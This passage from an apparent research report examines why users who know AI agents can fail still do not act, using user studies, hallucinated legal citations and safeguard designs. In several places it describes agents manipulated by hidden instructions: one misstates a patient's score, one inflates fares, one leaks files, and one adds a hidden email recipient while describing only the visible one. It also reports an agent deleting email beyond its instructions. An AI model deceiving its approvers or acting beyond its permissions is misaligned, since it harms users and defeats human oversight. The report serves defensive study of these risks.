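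A user working alone relaxes only after a run of apparent successes, but a new employee at an organization may start with settings that somebody else relaxed months ago. Anthropic's August announcement gives the example of Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. That may well be safer than having 550 people approve prompts by reflex, but it applies one decision, right or wrong, to everyone, including people whose work differs from the work the company tested the setting on.

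Pressure can also lead companies to correct unsafe habits. According to the same announcement, another customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. The seller chose this customer story, but it describes a company that noticed a deviation becoming normal and changed the system. Landymore reports a stricter response, in which executives at Meta and other companies banned employees from using OpenClaw on their work computers.

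## Why awareness of risk often does not change behavior

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, but this is self-reported, and someone who checks one answer in 20 could truthfully say the same.

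The awareness-action gap is the difference between knowing that a risk exists and acting on it. The term covers several problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Three gaps under one name

Suppose an AI agent inflates a fare for three travelers who all know that agents make mistakes. The first doesn't notice anything odd about the price. The second notices that it looks high but assumes it must be a busy weekend. The third suspects the agent and means to look up the real fare, but a meeting is about to start, so they book anyway. Telling these travelers again that agents can fail would add little.

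| Gap | What the user has | What is missing | Failure modes that help explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing gap | General knowledge that agents fail | Noticing this failure | Task-focused tunneling, vigilance degradation |
| Interpretation gap | A signal they have noticed | An understanding of what it means | Transparency preference, algorithmic adherence |
| Intention-behavior gap | An intention to protect themselves | The act, or enough of it | Utility override, partial verification |

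Some failure modes could fit more than one row. Algorithmic adherence can lead a user to explain away an odd result or keep them from looking for one. In partial verification, a user checks only part of what they intended to check, then fails to notice faults in the part they skipped.

Utility override explains the intention-behavior gap only when the user meant to be careful. For example, a user might plan to read every permission prompt, then stop because the agent is saving so much time. There is no gap when a user weighs the risk and decides to accept it, because that user is acting as they intended.

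Researchers can tell these gaps apart only if they measure more than one thing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI errors, records separately whether each study measured skepticism, verification or reliance. Elangovan and colleagues use a similar distinction to classify what people type after a chatbot's answer. Their labels separate people who only voice doubt from those who ask whether a claim was fabricated or abandon the task because of the problem. Researchers can use such labels to count the people who express doubt and then do nothing more.

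### What HAT-Lab's severity ratings show

Li and colleagues coined the term "awareness-action gap" to describe a result from HAT-Lab's medical task, in which the agent overstated a patient's depression score. Participants rated the problem's severity at 4.33 out of 5, the highest of the nine scenarios, but noticed something unusual in only 7.3% of cases. The researchers conclude that users know when a task is risky but don't act more safely.

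The severity ratings are poor evidence for this because participants probably gave them after learning about the attack. The cover letter questionnaire discloses the manipulation in the same question that asks how serious it is, and the medical questionnaire may have done the same. People who learn that a hidden instruction changed a patient's score will naturally call that serious, even if the danger never occurred to them during the task.

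The question also measures how bad people think such a problem would be, not how likely they think it is. Many people would rate a plane crash as extremely severe and still board a plane calmly, because they think a crash is very unlikely.

The 7.3% in the other half of the comparison measures whether participants noticed something wrong, not whether they protected themselves. A participant who saw nothing wrong with the depression score had no particular danger to act on. The result is therefore evidence about the noticing gap, although Li and colleagues present it as a failure to act.

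The study's own figure also complicates the claim. According to its caption, participants noticed more in the scenarios they rated as more severe, as one would expect if a sense of danger made people more careful. The medical task is an exception, since its 7.3% is below the average for all tasks. There are also only nine scenarios, and different people did different ones. If the 7.3% comes from the static disclaimer group, it represents only about four people. People could also have rated a problem as more severe because they had spotted it themselves.

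A result described earlier is better evidence for the noticing gap. Participants who knew of problems with AI, or were unsure, still reported nothing unusual in over 90% of tasks, although some of the faults may have been too hard to find.

HAT-Lab also provides some evidence of the interpretation gap. Participants who saw the static disclaimer correctly described the manipulation in only about a third of the tasks where they reported something unusual. In the others, they may have sensed that something was wrong without knowing what, or reacted to something harmless.

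The experiment provides very little evidence about the intention-behavior gap. Over 90% of the participants in the reminder and alert groups who noticed something said they would be more cautious in future, but Li and colleagues did not later check whether they were.

### How far intentions change behavior

Psychologists have tested this for many other intentions. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group. In each, the treatment significantly strengthened people's intention to do something, and the researchers then measured what people did.

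On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36. If both measures follow a normal curve, the average person in the treatment group exceeded about 75% of the comparison group in intention but only about 64% in behavior. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. Strengthening people's intentions therefore changed their behavior, but by less than the change in intention might suggest.

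Surveys can make intentions look more powerful than they are. Prestwich (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, describes an analysis of 422 studies with 82,107 participants, in which intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behavior, a strong relationship equivalent to a correlation of about 0.53. But part of it may come from habit, since people who already check their work tend to intend to keep checking it. Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that how well something predicts behavior doesn't tell us how much changing it would change behavior.

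Webb and Sheeran's analysis predates AI agents by many years, so its figures can't be used to predict how many users who intend to check an agent's work will do so. This intention is probably a particularly hard one to keep. Someone who intends to get a flu shot can book an appointment and has to act only once, but a user checking an agent's work has to remember to do it many times a day, usually while trying to finish something else, and often nothing marks the moment when a check is needed. Users may keep the intention in mind and still not connect it with the email they are about to approve.

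### Believing that a precaution will work

A person who takes a threat seriously may still do nothing if they think the available precautions are useless. This is a central idea in protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers introduced in 1975 and later revised. According to the theory, people judge both the threat and their own ability to deal with it:

| Judgment | What a user of an AI agent might ask |
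|---|---|
| Severity | How bad would it be if the agent leaked my files? |
| Vulnerability | How likely is that to happen to me? |
| Response efficacy | Would reading the permission prompts prevent it? |
| Self-efficacy | Could I recognize a dangerous request? |
| Response cost | How much time would it take? |

HAT-Lab's rating covers only the first row. A participant could rate it five out of five and still see no reason to act, because they think the problem is rare or don't believe they could spot it.

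The other judgments matter because a check is worthwhile only when p × d × L > c. The probability of a fault (p) and the loss it causes (L) describe the threat, while the share of faults a check catches (d) and the time it takes (c) describe the response. In the earlier example, a one-minute check that catches half of all faults is worth making if more than 2% of tasks contain a fault. One user may believe their check is this good, while another, who can't read code, thinks theirs would catch only one fault in ten, which raises their threshold to 10%. If a news story then convinces both that 5% of tasks go wrong rather than 1%, the first user now has a reason to check, but the second still doesn't.

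Further warnings might eventually persuade the second user to check, but checking would help little if they are right to doubt their ability to spot faults. If they underestimate that ability, showing them how to spot a fault would help more than another warning. People can also overestimate their ability. Most HAT-Lab participants were confident that they could spot problems in AI output, but their confidence did not predict who would.

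Some evidence suggests that interventions can change behavior by addressing several beliefs. *How Effective are Behavior Change Interventions* analyzes 123 interventions based on the theory of planned behavior, a related theory that also includes people's belief in their ability to act. On average, the interventions changed behavior by 0.50 standard deviations. An average over so many different interventions can't show how much of the effect came from that belief, but it does show that behavior can change despite the intention-behavior gap.

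### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Lawyers are a useful test outside the laboratory because they have a professional duty to check what they file and have had years of warnings about AI. In June 2023, a New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers had submitted cases that ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time that he hoped the story would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. By May 2025, he was calling that hope naive.

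Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations. It covers decisions where the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill, a legal data company, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026) gives a worldwide total of 1,870 for August 11. The database therefore grew by about five cases a day over those two months, though some of those added may be older decisions.

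In the United States, 885 of these cases involve people representing themselves, who may never have heard of the problem, and 587 involve lawyers. Some people may not realize they are using a tool that can invent text. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the tools in the database include Grammarly, which people often use for proofreading.

Vaquill counted 4 US cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. This looks like proof that lawyers are getting more careless, but it isn't, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers prepared with AI. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

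recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that reach the database

The count for 2026 is about 26 times the count for 2024, but it could have risen that steeply even while lawyers became more careful. As a hypothetical example, suppose that lawyers now file 13 times as many AI-assisted documents, and that judges and opponents, who have learned to look for invented citations, catch four times the share they used to. The share of AI-assisted filings with invented material would then have halved (13 × 4 × 0.5 = 26). Even so, warnings and penalties have not eliminated the problem. To find out how much they have reduced it, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings from each year.

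### Cases where the lawyer knew

A count also can't show whether the lawyers knew about the risk. Individual decisions show that some knew something about it, and that they failed for different reasons.

In December 2025, an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 over false citations. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, the partner told the court that she knew AI could hallucinate but did not understand that it could invent case law. She had published an article about the dangers of using AI without verification. Another court had sanctioned her for at least 12 invalid citations.

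If her account is true, she knew about the risk in general but did not apply that knowledge to the citations in front of her, which is the noticing gap. She also knew that other partners would review the brief, and they did. But lead counsel said he did not see checking the cases as part of his final review, so each may have relied on the other to check them.

A Louisiana case fits the interpretation gap. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the brief without reviewing it, believing it was now accurate. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented. The lawyer had acted on the errors he knew about, but he did not take them as a sign that Claude's other quotations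 needed checking.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a partner at the firm Butler Snow added five false or misleading citations from ChatGPT to two motions without looking them up. He admitted that he had known about the firm's limits on using AI and had not followed them. Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* reports that the court found he knew from the firm's warnings and policies that AI makes things up. Butler Snow told the court that its lawyers had been "tempted by the convenience" of AI.

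The partner's failure to verify the citations is closer to the intention-behavior gap or to utility override, depending on what he meant to do. He said these were the only two times he had used AI without verifying the citations. If so, he normally intended to check them but failed to here. The colleague who signed and filed the motions did not know the citations came from AI, and said he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added.

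Even a direct warning from a judge may not change a user's behavior. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer whose June 2025 brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation. After the court reminded him of his duty to verify his cases, he submitted a proposed brief that cited another nonexistent case. He said he had put his original brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct.

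These accounts call for some caution, because a lawyer facing a penalty has a reason to claim ignorance or to describe a habit as a rare lapse. The decisions also cover only lawyers who were caught. Many others may have read about *Mata v. Avianca*, started checking every citation and never appeared in the database. The decisions show that a lawyer can know about the risk and still fail to act on it, but they don't show how often knowing about it prevents this.

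Penalties may also be too small to deter lawyers who knowingly skip the check. Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000 among the US lawyer cases with a recorded amount. Suppose a lawyer values an hour of their time at $300 and can catch every invented citation in a brief by spending an hour checking it. If a $3,000 penalty were the only possible loss, checking would be worthwhile only if an unchecked brief had more than a 10% chance of incurring it. This supports the Alabama court's view that modest fines are not a sufficient deterrent. The court instead publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

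A larger penalty gives lawyers a stronger reason to check, but they also need to know how. The Louisiana lawyer had already tried to correct his draft by asking Claude to fix the quotations. He needed to know that this was no substitute for reading the original decisions.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. These systems include many of those used in recruitment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, for some and August 2, 2028, for others.

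Telling staff about automation bias is a weak remedy on its own. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, discussed earlier, found that instructions did not prevent the bias. A recruiter can know that people tend to defer to machines and still accept an agent's inflated account of a candidate, because deferring to the agent feels the same as agreeing with it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than awareness. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override its decisions and stop it. These requirements address failures to notice and interpret signs of risk, and give people who intend to intervene a way to do so. Overseers may still not use these abilities, so a company would still have to test whether its staff catch faults in practice.

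### What awareness alone can achieve

In HAT-Lab, participants who knew of problems with AI or were unsure reported something unusual in 9.5% of tasks, compared with 5.0% for the others. As a rough estimate, if knowledge caused the whole difference, informing the others would have raised the overall rate from 8.3% to 9.5%. The gain is small partly because most participants already had some awareness. It would be larger among people who knew nothing about AI's faults, but even the first group reported nothing unusual in most tasks.

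That estimate may be too optimistic, since people who have heard about AI problems may differ in other ways from people who haven't. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of incidents were more likely to approve an agent's actions without close review, although the survey could not show why.

What users know about a risk probably matters as well. A lawyer can know that "AI can make mistakes" without knowing that a citation in perfect legal format may refer to a case that never existed. A lawyer who does know this has a specific reason to look up each case. Similarly, a traveler who knows that an agent can carry medical details from one task into another knows to check the "special requirements" field of a flight booking.

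Awareness may be most useful before a task begins, when people have time to think and one decision can cover everything that follows. A user who knows that agents can leak files can keep a passport scan out of the folder the agent can read. They then don't have to notice a suspicious request for the scan, understand what the request means or interrupt their work to refuse it. Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues similarly keep credentials off-limits.

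## Which measures lead users to act

A measure helps only if it addresses the step at which users fail. A more prominent alert can help someone who overlooked a problem, but it does little for someone who saw the problem and had no practical way to check it. Researchers also study different outcomes. Some record whether people noticed a fault, others whether they refused a harmful action, and others only what people say they will do in future.

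| Measure | Step it targets | What the main evidence measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder or alert during the task | Notice the signal | Whether people reported anything unusual |
| Prompt that shows an action's consequences | Understand it | Which requests people approved |
| Making people think before they see the AI's answer | Judge that it applies here | Whether people followed wrong advice |
| Fewer or better-timed prompts | Weigh it against the cost of acting | Which requests people approved, and what they preferred |
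| Practice with simulated attacks | Judge that it applies here | What people said they would do |
| Restricted permissions, isolation, undo and automatic screening | None, because they can work without the user | What the agent managed to do |

### Warnings during the task

In HAT-Lab, participants noticed something unusual in 8.6% of tasks with the static disclaimer, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the interruptive alert. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning has to interrupt the user to be effective. Their results better support the weaker claim that a warning during the task works better than one at the start.

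Users acted on 36 of 180 tasks (20%) with the reminder and 47 of 549 (9%) with the disclaimer. This difference is unlikely to be chance, even if each person's three answers count as only one. With the alert, users acted on 45 of 180 tasks (25%), nine more than with the reminder. That difference could be chance, since a simple test gives a p-value of about .26 and the 95% interval runs from about 4 percentage points in favor of the reminder to 14 in favor of the alert. The uneven group sizes discussed earlier weaken this comparison further.

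The alert seems to have improved participants' understanding more than the disclaimer did. Participants correctly described the manipulation in 17.2% of tasks with the alert and 2.7% with the disclaimer. Those were about two-thirds and one-third, respectively, of the tasks in which they reported anything. However, if the alert's text hinted at the problem, some participants may have repeated the hint. Others may have answered "yes" because the alert itself was unusual.

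Even with the alert, participants reported nothing unusual in 75% of tasks. If the alert appeared in all of those tasks, most people dismissed or forgot an explicit warning about the output in front of them. If it appeared in only some, a reliable alert could do more than this result suggests. A real product would also need a way to recognize suspicious output without constant false alarms. HAT-Lab couldn't test this because almost every task contained a fault.

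The alert's effect depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question with sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Review and answer email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Compare transport options | 7.9% | 15% |

If equal numbers of people did each of the three sets of tasks, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, and the percentages in the last column represent ten, eight, three and three people. The cover letter and transport tasks belonged to the same set, as did the search and email tasks, so the same 40 people produced all four results. Differences between people therefore can't explain why the alert worked so much better on some tasks. But Li and colleagues chose these four of the nine tasks to illustrate the contrast, which probably exaggerates it.

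They attribute the contrast to the effort of checking. Participants could see the odd spelling in the letter, but the real fare and the deleted emails were not in front of them.

This fits the rule that a check is worth making when p × d × L > c. An alert raises the user's estimate of p, the chance of a fault, but doesn't make the check easier or more likely to succeed. An alert about a fare would probably help more if it linked to the other company's own price.

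### Making people think before they defer

Users can acknowledge an alert with a click, without thinking about it. Cognitive forcing designs make people engage with a decision before they can defer to an AI. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) explains that these designs withhold the AI's recommendation at first but provide information relevant to it. People then have to consider the options themselves.

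In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people. Participants overrelied on the AI less often with cognitive forcing than when they saw only a recommendation and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. This is a limitation because, in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who enjoyed such thinking less deferred to AI more.

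The experiment predates today's agents and involved advice, where the person still makes the decision. An agent may finish a step before its user sees anything, so a designer would have to choose when to make the user think. For example, before an agent pays an invoice, the interface could ask the user how much they expect to pay. Someone who enters $400 and then sees a payment of $4,000 can notice the mismatch without having been suspicious beforehand.

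This would work only when users already know roughly what to expect. Even if participants in HAT-Lab's travel task had been required to compare the fares themselves, they would still have compared a real fare with a false one. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* makes the related objection that current designs explain only the machine's choice and give people little help in weighing alternatives.

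The extra effort also rules out using cognitive forcing for every action. A user who faces 300 prompts in a session will not write down an expectation before each one. Cognitive forcing is better suited to a few actions that could do serious damage, such as payments and deletions.

### Showing what an action will do

A prompt can describe an action accurately and still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks ordinary, but sending the file breaks the user's instruction.

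The researchers tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers. Each person used one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
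| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

This is better evidence of protective behavior than HAT-Lab provides, because it records what people decided to do. The better prompts made people more discerning as well as more cautious. From the first row to the last, approvals of harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points, approvals of legitimate ones fell by only 6, and d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8.

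Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organizing those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence statement than with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either prompt.

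Participants also saw a mixture of requests that few users will face. Suppose only ten of 1,000 requests are harmful. At the rates in the table, replacing the short description with the consequence statement would stop about three more harmful actions, but users would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend roughly 4.7 more hours in total. If the system could pick out 50 risky requests, including all ten harmful ones, and show the consequence statement only for those, it would stop just as many harmful actions. Users would then spend only about 14 more minutes and refuse two or three more legitimate requests.

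The consequence statements in the experiment were always correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on the statements as they previously relied on the agent, and suggest testing whether people notice deliberately wrong ones. In a separate test without participants, the software that produces the statements missed 11% of the requests that broke the user's instructions.

Who writes the approval prompt also matters. If an agent adds a hidden recipient to an email and then describes only the visible one, the user approves something different from what the agent will do. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared prompts written by the agent with prompts generated from the action itself by separate software. Fifteen language models, acting as approvers, caught 30% of the attacks with the agent's description and 98% with the software's. They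 also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

No people took part in those tests, so the figures don't measure how many attacks a person would catch. The comparison is still a good reason to generate the description independently, because a careful reader can't object to a recipient missing from the prompt.

### Fewer prompts and better-timed ones

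Yan's experiment suggests that reserving prompts for serious actions saves time, but it doesn't support the expectation that people will then have more attention for each one. Besides the group that wrote standing rules, one group approved every action. In another, a language model automatically allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the user's request.

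| | Approve every action | Automatic review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

With automatic review, people saw fewer prompts but blocked no more of the excess actions. The small difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. Eighteen prompts in a short session are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from automatic review over a full working day.

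People who wrote their own rules did worse, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The other groups approved 40% and 46%. Yan's data don't show why the rates differed, but some of the difference may come from recruitment, because Yan later added participants only to the standing-rules group.

Participants did distinguish between actions. In every group, at least 84% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome. Between 21% and 48% allowed it to announce publicly that they were traveling. Some approvals may therefore reflect what participants wanted more than inattention.

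When users review an agent's work affects how much of it a mistake can spoil. If an agent makes a mistake in step 3 of a 20-step task and the user reviews only the finished work, the agent may build 17 more steps on that mistake. A checkpoint after step 5 reduces this to two. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in a study of 48 people from a university. Salerno and colleagues report that participants preferred checkpoints during the task to a single confirmation at the end. However, six of the seven trials contained errors, and people may find checkpoints less worthwhile when an agent seldom makes mistakes.

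Some systems ask users to approve a whole plan before work starts. One readable plan can replace dozens of prompts, and it lets users reject an unwanted step before the agent acts. But approving a plan can't reveal mistakes the agent makes later. In the invoice example, a plan to add up the invoices and send the auditor the totals would have looked sound. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research by He and others in which involving users in planning did not help them trust an agent to the right degree. Serious actions therefore still need a separate check after the user has approved the plan.

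A refusal also needs to have the effect the user wants. If someone refuses to let an agent upload a file to one website, the agent may reasonably look for another way to share it. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that choice, a user may notice the danger, press "Deny" and still not prevent the harm.

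### Training by experience

Li and colleagues suggest using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", where people encounter a compromised agent without real harm. Their main evidence is that over 90% of participants who noticed a risk with the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. They call these participants "deceived users" in their introduction, but all of them had noticed a risk, so the figure provides little evidence about those who missed every fault, who need training most.

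The figure also measures an intention. Participants stated it at the end of a study that had just revealed at least some of the attacks to them, when few people would say they planned to carry on as before. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran combined, treatments changed behavior only a little over half as much as they changed intentions.

Other evidence shows that people can learn from a failure, at least briefly. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent faults after seeing which of their solutions had failed, though this was within one session and on similar tasks. By contrast, the physicians trained to evaluate AI output still did worse when the AI's recommendations contained errors.

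Phishing training offers a model for a better test. Employers send their staff harmless imitations of fraudulent emails and teach those who fall for them. To test whether the teaching works, they can train only a randomly chosen half of the staff, send everyone more imitations over the following months, and count how many people in each half are fooled. A similar test for AI agents would give trained and untrained people the same agent weeks after the training, make it fail in a few tasks, and record who stopped it or corrected its work.

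Most of the tasks in such a test would have to contain no faults. In HAT-Lab, nearly every task contained one, so a trainee might learn to distrust everything. That would look like success in the simulator, but at work the trainee would either waste time on needless checks or soon stop checking.

Lessons about agents may also be harder to apply to new tasks. Someone who has learned to spot an odd spelling in a cover letter is no better prepared to notice an inflated fare. Li and colleagues say that the experience turned vague worries about privacy into specific ones, such as data leaking from one tool to another. If so, training might work best when it teaches users to ask a question that applies to many tasks, such as who will receive their data.

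### Limits that do not depend on attention

A limit that the user sets before the task can prevent harm that nobody notices. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, about 328 protected themselves. Suppose a limit blocks the harmful action for 600 of them. If the remaining 400 protect themselves at the same rate, another 131 are safe, for a total of 731. The real total might be lower, because the actions that get past a limit may also be harder to recognize.

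Restricted permissions are the simplest limit. In Yan's experiment, both actions that read private data went beyond the user's request. Ten of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "never" for private data, which blocked all 20 attempts. Another 23 chose "ask" and approved 32 of 46 permission requests. The people who chose "ask" may already have been more willing to share their data, but the rule gave most of them no protection from these actions.

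Broad rules can also block useful work. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the agent from booking the airport ride the user had asked for. Narrower rules, for example about the amount or the recipient, would avoid some of these conflicts but take longer to write.

A limit must also be more than an instruction, because an agent can lose an instruction, as Yue's did. Without permission to delete or move email, the agent could not have emptied her inbox even after losing the instruction. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about plain-language rules that the agent has to interpret, and compare them to asking the agent to promise to behave.

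Separate software can enforce such rules, but it has to recognize which actions they cover. Yan tested a program that used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories. A "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and it blocked 4% of the tools it shouldn't have. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

Sandboxes and other isolated workspaces confine the agent to part of a computer or to copies of the user's files. Anthropic describes this approach as safe but laborious, because users have to set up each new capability, and any task that needs the internet or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Users therefore have a reason to loosen the limits. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" click widens an agent's permissions and that nothing narrows them again. Permissions that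 expire when a task ends would help.

Making an action reversible reduces the loss if the action is wrong. If an undo button cuts the loss in the earlier example from 100 minutes to five, the one-minute check is worth making only when more than 40% of tasks have a fault, up from 2%. Users can then skip most checks on reversible actions and save their attention for the rest. Yan suggests a short countdown before a reversible action, during which the user can cancel it, and an option to undo it afterward. Undo doesn't help when the agent sends a password to a stranger, and it helps with a deleted file only if the user discovers the loss while a copy still exists.

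Automatic screening checks an action just before an agent carries it out. In a test by Hossain and colleagues with two small language models, a screen reduced the number of harmful actions the agents carried out from 110 to 13 in 240 runs that contained an attack. Without attacks, the agents completed 206 of 240 tasks with the screen and 214 without it. These were simulated tasks, and the screen had access to almost everything the agents did. When it had access to only part of their activity and blocked whatever it couldn't assess, one agent's completion rate for legitimate tasks fell to about 77%.

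Designers have to trade missed dangers against needless blocks. The first stage of Anthropic's screen, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a small test set. Adding a second, more careful stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In a session with 300 ordinary actions, users would face about one needless block instead of about 25. Users would probably turn off a screen that interrupted them 25 times, so the two-stage version may protect more people even though it misses more dangers.

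More HAT-Lab participants wanted warnings than wanted some of these limits. When asked which protections agents should have, 61.1% chose real-time warnings and 55.8% chose periodic reminders. Limits on what an agent can do by itself were nearly as popular (54.1%), but only 31.7% wanted to keep permissions and data separate between applications. This separation might have kept the heart surgery details out of the flight booking even if no one noticed them.

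### The costs of automatic protection

Like warnings, automatic safeguards can create misplaced trust. Users who know that automatic screening is running may stop reading the prompts that still appear, even though the screening was never meant to catch a false price. Wang and colleagues add that users can't judge how far to trust a safeguard they never see, or find out why it blocked something. In Yan's experiment, people reported a similarly high sense of control with all three designs, although one blocked far fewer excess actions. Their sense of control was a poor guide to how well the system protected them.

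A designer can make the limits of a safeguard clearer by stating what it does and does not cover. A user who reads "This tool blocks deletions outside your project but does not check prices" can tell that they need to check prices themselves. A general message that protection is on could suggest that prices are safe too.

Another objection is that people lose the skill of reviewing an agent's work when software does most of the reviewing. Bainbridge's argument about automation applies here, since people see only the cases the software couldn't settle. People are also more likely to miss faults that are rare. An employer could address both problems by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that staff should refuse. The tests would give staff practice and show how many such requests they catch, although staff might learn to recognize the tests.

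The objection is weaker when users were catching few risks anyway. Most of Anthropic's testers approved an obviously dangerous command, so a screen would have removed little effective protection. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who reviews every action carefully has more protection to lose.

Safeguards can also make it unclear who is responsible. Suppose a recruiter's agent sends a candidate's medical details to the wrong person. The recruiter assumed the screen would catch such mistakes, the IT department chose the settings, and the supplier had warned that the screen misses some of them. Each relied on someone else, as the partners in the Illinois case may have done. An employer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who sets the agent's permissions, who reviews what the screen lets through and who can stop the agent. Those people also need enough time and access to do these jobs,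 or they will be blamed for mistakes they had no real chance to prevent.
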